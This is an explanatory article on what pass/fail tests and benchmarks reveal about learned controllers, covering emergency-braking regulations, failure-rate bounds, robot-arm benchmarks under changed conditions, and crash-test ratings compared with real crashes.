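Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, runs similar tests in which cars approach dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it awards points rather than a pass or fail. A car that brakes late and hits the dummy slowly can score better than one that does not brake at all. Since 2026 the programme has scored crash avoidance as one of four stages, alongside safe driving, crash protection and post-crash safety. A poor score lowers the car's star rating and may reduce sales, but it does not keep the car off the market.

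When a test has a sharp pass/fail limit, the permitted error in the test speed can decide the result. Suppose a car brakes at the last possible moment from 100 km/h and stops just short of the target. If the test driver arrives at 101 km/h and the car brakes equally hard from the same point, it hits the target at 14 km/h. Grading the result reduces this problem, and NHTSA's 2026 proposal would clarify the speed tolerances.

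### Why regulators like fixed marks

Fixed marks are easy to enforce. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit emergency braking to nearly all their US vehicles, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95%. But critics argued that without a government standard nobody could be sure the systems worked well, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. A count of fitted systems doesn't measure how well they brake. With a published test, the agency can buy a car, drive it at a target and show the manufacturer whether it stopped in time.

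A test with few runs is also cheap, and the results are comparable if everyone takes the same one. If someone disputes a result, the test can be repeated with the same setup, and UNECE requires authorities to record their settings for that reason. A pass mark of "no contact" is also hard to dispute. Regulation No. 171 sorts its requirements by how firmly they can be checked. It uses "shall" for what a system must always do, "shall aim to" for what circumstances may sometimes prevent, and "shall be designed to" for what an authority can verify better from the design than from a test. A track test can settle whether a system meets the first kind of requirement, while the other two leave more room for negotiation.

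A fixed pass mark is worth having if it removes bad systems, even if it doesn't prove that the ones that pass are very reliable. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that NHTSA estimated FMVSS 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, and that the Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay to the standard unnecessary and dangerous.

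The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents GM, Toyota, Volkswagen and others, sued to overturn FMVSS 127 in January 2025, and the case is still pending. It considers avoiding contact at 100 km/h unrealistic, and predicts that cars built to the rule will drive erratically. The second objection concerns a trade-off, because the easiest way to avoid every target is to brake early and often, which can cause false alarms. Land Line reports 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked for no obstacle, some of them to a standstill in a traffic lane. FMVSS 127 has only two false-alarm tests, and whether the rule would make this problem worse depends on how well they represent everything harmless that a car drives past.

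### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a controller fails each trial with probability $q$, independently of the others. The probability that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is large, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a large $q$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

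The approximation holds for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Engineers know it as the rule of three.

| Trials, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A network that hits the lorry about once in seven approaches could still complete 20 in a row without hitting it. The 13.9% bound means that any network with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that this network fails that often, or that there is a 95% probability that it fails less often.

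If one of 300 trials fails, the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes 473 trials in total with no further failures.

How likely a controller is to pass shows more directly what a test can filter out:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 20 trials | Chance of passing 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | practically none |
| 10% | 12% | practically none |
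| 1% | 82% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% |

Twenty trials are enough to catch a system that fails half the time. But they barely distinguish a system that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in 1,000, even though the second would crash a tenth as often.

The two-run tests of Regulation No. 171 prove much less. Since the authority allows one repeat, a system that succeeds in a single run with probability $p$ passes with probability

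$$p^2 + 2p^2(1-p) = p^2(3 - 2p).$$

A system that hits the target in one run out of five therefore passes 90% of the time, and one that hits it in half its runs passes half the time. By the same 5% standard as before, a pass under this rule shows only that the failure rate is below about 86%. UNECE also relies on the manufacturer's own documented evidence, and calls these runs a minimum set that confirms it. But a reader told only that a system passed can't tell how much of the confidence in it comes from the track runs.

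### Very rare failures

The same reasoning gives an upper bound of $3/T$ on the hourly failure rate after $T$ hours without a failure. Aviation engineers usually aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, they would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years to fly that many hours.

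Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, give an even higher figure, estimating that traditional verification of neural flight controllers requires hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Without failures, 300 billion hours would correspond to a rate of one failure per 100 billion hours, so their figure assumes either a stricter target or a more demanding kind of demonstration. They conclude that most of the argument for such a controller has to rest on a runtime safety filter. Tests of representative cases support but do not prove the claim that the filtered system is safe.

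The classic statement for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one death occurred on the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would need to experience roughly 96 deaths.

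Measuring the rate of less serious events takes far less driving. Police-reported crashes happened about 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough evidence that a system matches that rate. Developers can therefore learn about minor crashes from road driving fairly quickly, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths.

Track tests provide more evidence per mile than road driving because nearly every run is dangerous. Suppose cars encounter a certain kind of cut-in once in 100,000 miles, and 300 test runs without a crash show that the controller crashes in at most 1% of such cut-ins. Crashes of that kind then happen at most once in 10 million miles. Showing this directly would have taken 30 million miles of driving without such a crash. The estimate depends on knowing how often these cut-ins happen and on the test runs resembling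 the cut-ins that drivers meet.

### Three assumptions behind the bound

The calculation treats the trials as independent. But a controller with fixed weights tends to respond the same way each time, so repeating the same approach to the same target on the same track adds little information. Suppose a tester draws 20 cases at random and runs each 15 times, for 300 clean runs. If every repeat was certain to give the same result as the first run, the test contains only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 13.9% instead of 1%. In practice the bound is somewhere in between, because light, temperature and speed vary a little from run to run. For a given number of runs, adding cases usually provides more information than adding repeats.

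Like the certificates from ranked test runs, the bound holds only for the conditions from which the tester drew the cases. If an engineer picks 300 approaches because they are easy to set up, the 1% bound does not apply to driving on roads. Regulation No. 171 requires a surface with enough grip for the expected result, which makes sense for checking a declared speed but excludes slippery roads. For untested conditions within the system's limits, the manufacturer has to satisfy the authority through an audit. The test itself can also be wrong. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the scenario with a partly hidden pedestrian (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

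The system used on the road must be the same as the one that passed the test. But a driver assistance system that works only on motorways may have to be modified before it will switch on at a test track. UNECE allows this if the manufacturer documents the change and shows that it does not affect the results.

Updates after approval are a larger problem. In 2018, the magazine Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 took 152 feet to stop from 60 mph. Tesla sent out a software update within days, and the same car then stopped in 133 feet. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because another update could trigger false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking. In both cases, the earlier tests had been run on software that the cars no longer used. UNECE's regulations tie an approval to a software identification number, so an inspector can at least see which version the authority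 approved.

### Tuning to the published cases

A manufacturer that knows the test cases can improve its product on those cases without improving it on others. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, began crashing cars into a barrier that overlaps only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016, IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one would have earned that rating again. Passengers had less protection than the rating suggested, although no manufacturer had cheated.

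Volkswagen cheated on the official emissions test by fitting its diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the duration of the drive. The cars used their full emission controls during the test and weaker ones on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. US regulators made this public in 2015. The software could detect the test because the test used the same published driving cycle for every car.

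Neither case involved a learned controller, but developers can unintentionally put a network in the same position. They run the published cases after each round of training and keep the version that does best. Much of the footage may show the same padded dummy car, which UNECE allows in place of a real one if it meets an ISO standard. The network can then become very good at recognising that dummy. The extended tests of Regulation No. 171 partly guard against this because they must include another type of vehicle.

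Repeated attempts weaken a pass even if nobody trains on the test. A network with a failure rate of 13.9% has a 5% chance of passing 20 trials. If a developer makes 20 such networks, all equally bad, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

A developer who makes 20 attempts can submit only the successful one, with a clean record. If the regulator knew about the other 19, it could require 40 clean trials instead of 20 for the same bound. The test report should state the number of attempts, because the regulator cannot make this correction without it.

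Keeping some test cases secret prevents most rehearsal. The authority's freedom to choose speeds and gaps under Regulation No. 157 works partly in this way, as do the road tests in both UN regulations. But secrecy removes some of the appeal of fixed marks, because two manufacturers may face tests of different difficulty, and one that fails can complain that its competitor's test was easier.

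## Whether a pass predicts behaviour in unfamiliar conditions

Secret cases and long test runs make it harder to pass by luck or rehearsal, but they don't make the cases resemble the road. Imagine that a regulator has tested the braking network so often that nobody doubts the result, a failure rate of 0.1%. On the road, 95% of approaches resemble the test cases, and the network fails on 0.1% of those too. The other 5% are unfamiliar, and it fails on 20% of them. If $s$ is the unfamiliar share, and $q_f$ and $q_u$ are the failure rates on familiar and unfamiliar approaches, the failure rate in use is

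$$q = (1-s)\,q_f + s\,q_u = 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01095.$$

The overall failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the benchmark's figure, and 91% of the failures come from the 5% of driving that is unfamiliar. The benchmark correctly measured $q_f$, the failure rate in familiar conditions, but more test runs in those conditions would not measure $s$, the share of driving that is unfamiliar, or $q_u$, the failure rate in that share.

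Developers who work towards the benchmark may also focus on the wrong failures. Cutting the benchmark failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the failure rate in use only from 1.10% to 1.01%. Halving the failure rate on unfamiliar approaches instead lowers the rate in use to 0.60%. A rival network that fails on 0.5% of familiar approaches and 5% of unfamiliar ones has five times the original network's failure rate on the benchmark, but it fails on only 0.73% of approaches in use.

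From 2013 to 2022, IIHS's test of vehicle-to-vehicle automatic braking used only a passenger car as its target. According to the institute's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, the struck vehicle is another passenger vehicle in 97% of US rear-end crashes, but in about 43% of the fatal ones a passenger vehicle hits a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck. IIHS research later showed that braking systems were less effective against the vehicles the test left out.

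### What can be unfamiliar

Novelty can enter the closed loop in several places, and a fixed test can sample some kinds much better than others.

| What has changed | Example for the braking network | What a fixed test can sample |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Wet road, worn brakes, full load | Most of it, because a few measurable quantities describe the change |
| Sensing | Darkness, fog, a camera knocked out of line | Known distortions at chosen strengths |
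| Objects or layout | A motorcycle, an overturned trailer | Only what somebody thought to list |
| Behaviour of others | The lorry reverses towards the car | Only moves scripted in advance |

To test changed dynamics, an engineer can choose five values each of friction, load and brake wear and run all 125 combinations. Objects have no comparable scale, so even a long list of obstacles can leave out the one that matters. Other drivers' behaviour is harder still to test, because they react to the car, and a script written in advance can't include their reactions.

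Controllers can also create unfamiliar conditions through their own mistakes. In a simulated task in *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robots, a robot had to put down a pair of glasses. When it misplaced them, the legs could fold into a position that was new to the network and that it couldn't handle. A tester who chooses the cases beforehand has no reason to include folded glasses, because they appear only after a particular error.

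### A drone in a different cave

Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, measured how a new layout affected controllers for a simulated drone. They trained a controller in a space with one large block, then tested it there and in a space with 23 pillars. They repeated the experiment with mine tunnels for training and a cavernous chamber as the new environment. Both environments were based on scans from a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In each environment, every controller flew between the same 100 pairs of points.

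The learned controller repeatedly samples 1,024 sequences of commands, simulates them, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. A trained network uses the goal and the shape of the nearby walls to choose which sequences to sample. For comparison, an untrained version samples around its previous command. A separate safety controller plans a collision-free route to the goal and follows it. The table gives the percentage of flights that succeeded.

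| Controller | Block (training) | Pillars (new) | Tunnels (training) | Chamber (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100 | 71 | 88 | 76 |
| Untrained sampling | 98 | 93 | 90 | 78 |
| Safety | 100 | 94 | 93 | 86 |
| Switching between learned and safety | 99 | 92 | 92 | 84 |

According to the paper's text, the learned controller fell from 93% to 76% in the large environments, but the results table lists the 93% under the safety controller.

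The learned controller flew around the block 100 times without a failure, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate there below about 3% with 95% confidence. Among the pillars, it failed 29% of the time. The bound was correct, but it applied only to the space with the block.

Part of any such drop may come from a harder environment rather than from having trained elsewhere, and the untrained version helps to separate the two causes. It lost 5 points among the pillars, where the learned controller lost 29, so most of the learned controller's drop probably came from having trained in a different space. In the chamber both lost 12 points, so there is no sign there that training made the learned controller more fragile. However, the chamber contains two mineshafts much like the training tunnels, so it may not have been very unfamiliar. The safety controller lost only 6 or 7 points in each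 pair, but it took an average of 133 seconds to complete a flight in the chamber, compared with 38 for the learned controller.

### Robot arms on altered tasks

Researchers have collected far more data on vision-language-action models, the robot controllers that take written instructions. Their usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove, on which many networks score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start. When the researchers moved the objects further or altered the task, the success rates of three leading networks fell sharply, in many cases to zero. The best of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, still scored 38% on one group of tasks with moved objects. In some runs the arm reached for a bottle that the researchers had removed, and closed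 its gripper on air. In others it carried out the usual task even though its instruction was a string of random letters.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten networks under seven kinds of change. These are success rates, in per cent, for four of them:

| Network | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
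| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| $\pi_0$-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

The first three networks' scores are within 3 points of each other on the unchanged tasks but span 55 points once the camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8% when the other camera was moved.

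These figures depend on how large a change the tester makes. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some move the camera by tens of degrees around the scene. $\pi_0$ scored 70.4% under Fei's layout changes but zero in one of Zhou's groups of tasks with moved objects. The 70.4% includes runs that only added irrelevant objects, which $\pi_0$ handled well.

A good robustness score can mislead too. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 16 points, largely because the network was ignoring them. On one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all, and when Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

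They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. If one change leaves 80% of the normal successes and another leaves 50%, the two together would leave 40% if their effects were independent. The network consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent. A benchmark that varies one thing at a time will therefore tend to overestimate performance when the light, the camera and the layout all differ.

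### Does the order survive?

The most recent of these comparisons also covers late commands and changed physics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran seven networks through 93,800 episodes, with 22 kinds of change at three strengths. Success was 79% to 97% on the unchanged tasks and 40% to 63% on the altered ones. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of normal success that a network keeps. The averages across the seven networks include:

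| What has changed | Alteration | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A patch hides 10–40% of the image | 33% |
| Sensing | Errors in the reported position of the gripper | 39% |
| Sensing | Motion blur | 46% |
| Dynamics | Commands take effect 1–5 steps late | 48% |
| Dynamics | Objects' mass and friction change by up to a factor of two | 70% |
| Objects | 1–5 irrelevant objects on the table | 78% |

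The researchers set the strength of each kind of change separately, so the table doesn't show that sensing is inherently the weak point. Averages also hide near-total failures by individual networks. UniVLA kept 2% of its normal success under motion blur, while another network kept 69%. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely, although it coped fairly well with typing errors and paraphrases.

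The benchmark did better at ranking the networks than at predicting their success rates. The best two and worst two networks on the unchanged tasks were also the best two and worst two on the altered ones, and the rank correlation is 0.88. For the ten networks in *LIBERO-Plus* it is 0.82, although several of those are versions of the same model. The ranking was less reliable for networks with similar scores. Two networks that scored 95.0% on the unchanged tasks scored 57.4% and 49.7% on the altered ones.

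*RoboLab* (2026) gives some evidence that rankings can also hold on physical robots. Four networks ranked in the same order on its simulated tasks as in RoboArena, a public comparison on real robots. Two unrelated orderings of four networks would agree by chance one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive.

The altered tasks do not give a failure rate for use in the field either. Chen and colleagues weight all 22 changes equally, ten of them visual, and note that their overall score "summarizes a specified test mixture". For a user with a slow network connection, the results for delayed commands are more relevant. For a user whose conditions are 95% normal, $\pi_{0.5}$ would fail on 4.7% of tasks, compared with 3.0% on the unchanged benchmark. This increase, by a factor of 1.6, is far below the factor of eleven in the braking example because $\pi_{0.5}$ fails fairly often even on familiar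 tasks. When a controller is more reliable on its test, a larger share of its failures comes from conditions outside the test.

### Training on the variations

Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate on altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, the rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

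The camera result is a real improvement for anyone who will mount the camera in different places. But the same automated process generated both the training runs and the test cases, so the network had already trained on moved cameras. The result does not show that the network would cope better with a kind of change the process had not generated.

Changing how the network represents movement helped where extra data had not. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes the arm's movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes, instead of along fixed axes in the room. It scored 66.0% with new starting poses, more than twice the figure after training on varied runs. With a moved camera it scored 69.7%, which was lower than the figure after that training. Developers have narrowed the gap since 2025, but by different amounts for different kinds of change.

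### Test ratings and real crashes

Car crash tests have been compared with real-world results for much longer. They examine a car's structure and restraints, not a controller, but the question is still whether a few staged cases predict results in mixed conditions.

Crash-test ratings often predict how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. IIHS's *About our tests*, which draws on 14 years of crash data, reports that when two similar vehicles collide head-on, a driver whose vehicle is rated good in the original moderate-overlap frontal test has a 46% lower risk of death than one whose vehicle is rated poor. For left-side crashes, IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reports a 70% lower risk, after adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world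 driver death risk*, drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in frontal impacts. This figure may be lower than the 46% partly because it covers frontal impacts in general, whereas the 46% figure covers crashes much like the staged one.

IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates between ratings and calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had not risen. The total includes lives saved by any improvements that manufacturers would have made without the tests, and IIHS was assessing its own programme. The comparisons between ratings are better evidence that the tests measure real differences in safety, although some of the gap in death rates may arise because careful drivers choose safer cars.

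A buyer can learn more from crash-test measurements than from the rating, because reducing them to a grade discards information about risk. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, pushing the pillar beside the driver inwards by 10 cm less was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. For most of the quantities studied, at least three-quarters of the cars were within the limit for a good rating, yet the measurement still predicted risk.

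Euro NCAP pedestrian scores predicted injuries less well outside the tested range. *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* found that pedestrians hit by medium-scoring cars had less severe injuries than those hit by low-scoring cars. Their risk of lasting impairment was 17% to 38% lower, depending on the severity of the impairment. The reduction was significant only where the speed limit was at most 50 km/h. The scores extended better to cyclists than to faster zones. Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues, in *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity*, found less severe injuries among cyclists too, but only when comparing high-scoring with medium-scoring cars.

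### Automatic braking in the dark

Automatic emergency braking is closer to a learned controller because the car has to sense the obstacle and act. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had 39% fewer rear-end crashes. The systems also prevented crashes above 25 mph, the highest speed in the institute's original test, so they helped in conditions the test didn't cover. But these studies compare cars with and without the system, so they show that automatic braking works, not that the rating identified the better systems. IIHS acknowledged that its test couldn't identify them at higher speeds.

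Daylight ratings of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians were a poor guide to performance at night, when about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* associates the systems with 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but finds no evidence that they worked in the dark on roads without street lights. When IIHS first rated the systems in darkness, 12 vehicles earned only a basic rating or no credit. Eight of those 12 had earned one of the top two ratings in daylight, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*.

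### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since nobody can test every condition, a system could try to recognise unfamiliar ones and switch to a more cautious safety controller. Ward and colleagues built a detector for this purpose for their drone. One network compresses the shape of the surroundings, within a cube 6 m on each side, into 128 numbers. A second network learns how common each combination of numbers was during training. If the current combination is improbable enough, the safety controller takes over.

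The combined system succeeded in 92% of flights among the pillars and 84% in the chamber, close to the safety controller's 94% and 86%. Its flights in the chamber averaged 51 seconds, compared with 133 for the safety controller. Ward and colleagues suggest that its success rate may be slightly lower because the detector misclassifies some situations, or because the safety controller fails more often when it takes over in a difficult state. But a difference of 2 points in 100 flights could also be chance.

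A detector like this measures how unusual an input is, which is only loosely related to whether the controller will fail. OpenVLA-OFT kept 92.4% success with new backgrounds, so a detector that flagged them would mostly interrupt successful runs. Moving one object changes much less of the image, yet in Zhou's tests it could reduce success to zero. Changed dynamics may not appear in the image at all. Black ice can look just like a wet road, and a monitor that compares expected with actual deceleration can detect the ice only after the car has started braking.

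Behaviour can also be unfamiliar because familiar images appear in an unfamiliar order. When a lorry rolls backwards, each frame may resemble one from training, and only the sequence is new.

Suppose the braking car has a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar approaches and 1% of familiar ones, and a backup that never fails. If the unfamiliar approaches that the detector misses are no more dangerous than the rest, the failure rate in use drops from 1.1% to 0.19%, but five out of six alarms interrupt an approach that the network would have handled. If the network fails on every unfamiliar approach that the detector misses, the failure rate is 0.59%, even though the detector catches the same 90%. A developer therefore needs to know how many failures the detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar inputs. That is difficult to measure in service because, as participants in the *Science of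 Safe AI* workshop noted, the correct answer is usually unavailable while the system runs.

### When a pass is informative

A benchmark failure rate is a fair estimate of the rate in use only if unfamiliar conditions are rare or the controller handles them nearly as well. With the rates from the start of this section, the true rate is at most twice the benchmark rate only if no more than 0.5% of approaches are unfamiliar. If the share stays at 5%, the network can fail on at most about 2% of unfamiliar approaches to meet the same limit. A developer can reduce the share by restricting the ODD, as long as something keeps the car inside it, or by adding the missing conditions to the test. Either way, someone has to record the conditions in which the cars actually drive, because the share cannot be measured on a test track.

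Ranking controllers with a test is easier than predicting their failure rates. A test that overrates every controller can still put them in roughly the right order if their performance drops by similar amounts in new conditions. A regulator can therefore be more confident using a fixed test to reject poor systems than using its scores to choose between two good ones.

The test cases also have to differ from the training cases about as much as the conditions in real use do. The original LIBERO tasks do not meet this requirement. Conditions that will change together in real use have to be changed together in the test.

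A test stops being informative once every product passes it. By the end of 2022, every car that IIHS tested earned the top rating in its original braking test. IIHS replaced it with a test that added faster runs, a motorcycle and a semitrailer, and four of the small SUVs in an early group were rated poor. IIHS reports that more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far have earned one of the top two ratings, so the new test may eventually need replacing too. The pedestrian test now covers both day and night because of a comparison of crash records in light and darkness.

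## Whether a pass predicts behaviour at high speed and high force

A parked lorry on a clear, dry road may be completely familiar to the braking network, yet the car can still hit it by arriving faster than it did in the test. Suppose a tester gives the car exactly the 12.7 m it needs to stop from 15 m/s, and it passes. If it enters the same gap at 30 m/s with the brakes fully on, they apply the same force over the same distance and so remove the same amount of energy. If $v_0$ is the speed from which the car can just stop, it hits the lorry at

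$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - v_0^2} = \sqrt{30^2 - 15^2} = 26 \text{ m/s}.$$

If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, and one is going twice as fast as the other, the faster car still has 75% of its energy where the slower one stops. It would hit an obstacle there at 87% of its initial speed, though a driver might expect about half.

Real brakes make the result worse. In each row below, the gap is just long enough to stop from 15 m/s.

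| Braking | Gap | Impact speed from 30 m/s | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, at 8.83 m/s² | 12.7 m | 26.0 m/s | 75% |
| After a delay of 0.5 s | 20.2 m | 28.4 m/s | 90% |
| After the delay, and only 6 m/s² from the higher speed | 20.2 m | 28.9 m/s | 93% |

The car travels 7.5 m during the delay at the lower speed and 15 m at the higher one. The last row represents an actuator limit. The brakes must absorb four times as much heat to stop the car from 30 m/s as from 15 m/s, and hot brakes can lose force.

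Tyres have a limit too, which braking and steering share. On a bend with a radius of 150 m, a car needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/150$, or 1.5 m/s² at 15 m/s and 6 m/s² at 30 m/s. If the tyres can supply 8.83 m/s² in total, the braking left over is

$$\sqrt{8.83^2 - 1.5^2} = 8.7 \text{ m/s}^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{8.83^2 - 6^2} = 6.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The bend barely affects braking at the lower speed but reduces it by a quarter at the higher one. The tyres also respond differently near their limit. At small slip angles (the angle between where a wheel points and where it is going), doubling the angle doubles the sideways force. Near the limit the force levels off, and the training data for a controller trained only on gentle driving contains no examples of this.

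The timing of the network's command matters as much as the physics. Suppose it always brakes one second before impact, at 8.83 m/s². At a speed of $v$ m/s, the car then has $v$ metres to stop in and needs $v^2/17.7$ metres, so it stops only from speeds up to 17.7 m/s. It stops from 15 m/s with more than 2 m to spare, so a test at that speed would not suggest a fault, but it hits the lorry at 6.8 m/s when braking from 20 m/s and at 19 m/s when braking from 30 m/s.

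### Emergency braking as test speeds rise

Current cars brake well at speeds at which many cars failed to a few years ago. The original IIHS test went up to 25 mph, while its 2024 test uses 31, 37 and 43 mph. A car at 43 mph has about three times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. In April 2024, IIHS gave one of the first ten small SUVs a good rating. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned a good or acceptable rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

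Results still vary widely between models. ConsumerAffairs' *Kia Telluride, Tesla Model Y earn IIHS Top Safety Pick+ awards* lists the September 2026 ratings for vehicle-to-vehicle braking: the Kia Telluride, Tesla Model Y and Toyota Crown Signia were rated good, the BMW 3 Series marginal, and the BMW i4 and GMC Canyon poor. Commercial vehicles did much worse in their first round of tests in October. CollisionWeek's *Cargo Vans and Work Pickups Lag* (2026) reports that of 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups, only the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 was rated good, and nine were marginal or poor.

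These ratings combine several speeds and targets, so they don't give an avoidance rate at each speed. According to The Brake Report, systems rated good stopped the car before impact in most scenarios, those rated acceptable prevented most of the slower collisions but struggled at higher speeds, especially with motorcycles, and those rated poor hit the motorcycle even in slower runs.

AAA, the US federation of motoring clubs, has published counts by speed. The latest for a car approaching a stationary target are from 2024. AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) gives the results up to 35 mph, and CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 100% of 2024 Model Vehicles with AEB Avoided Forwards* (2024) gives the result at 55 mph. The older figures come from AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022).

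| Year of test | Vehicles | Speed | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2024 models | 12, 25 and 35 mph, five runs at each | 100% |
| 2024 | 2017–2018 models | The same | 51% |
| 2024 | All vehicles tested | 55 mph | None |
| 2022 | Four 2022 models | 30 mph | 17 of 20 runs |
| 2022 | The same four | 40 mph | 6 of 20 runs |

The 2024 models avoided every collision at 35 mph but none at 55 mph, where they carried about two and a half times the energy. These figures don't cover 2026 models, and AAA's newest test, in November 2026, covered intersections instead of higher speeds. All four 2026 models avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026). In 2022, every run of AAA's two intersection tests ended in a collision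 with no braking beforehand, so newer systems also handle more kinds of situation.

### What the slower runs could have predicted

AAA also recorded where each 2022 model began braking and how hard it braked, so we can check an extrapolation from 30 to 40 mph. A car that brakes equally hard at both speeds needs (40/30)², or 16/9, times the distance to stop from 40 mph as from 30 mph. The second column below applies that factor to the distance each model used in its collision-free runs at 30 mph.

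| Model | Distance needed at 40 mph, scaled up from 30 mph | Distance at which it began braking at 40 mph | Collisions at 30 mph | Collisions at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Explorer | 20.0 m | 18.7 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Equinox | 20.1 m | 16.5 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda CR-V | 24.3 m | 25.7 m | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 26.3 m | 24.0 m | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The Explorer and the Equinox began braking about one second before impact at both speeds, like the network in the example above. The Explorer's error was almost entirely in its timing. It started braking 1.3 m too late and hit the target at 8 mph on average. The Equinox started 3.6 m too late. The formula, which assumes the car brakes as hard as it did at 30 mph, predicts an impact at about 17 mph. The Equinox hit at 22.5 mph, partly because its braking peaked at 0.87 g, compared with 1.07 g at 30 mph.

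A pass or fail at 30 mph would not have separated the Explorer from the RAV4, since neither hit the target. The distance left after stopping would have ranked them wrongly, because the Explorer stopped 2.1 m short and the RAV4 only 1.4 m. Their unused braking capacity distinguished them. The Explorer had averaged 0.82 g, close to what tyres can deliver, while the RAV4 had averaged 0.52 g and could brake harder at 40 mph.

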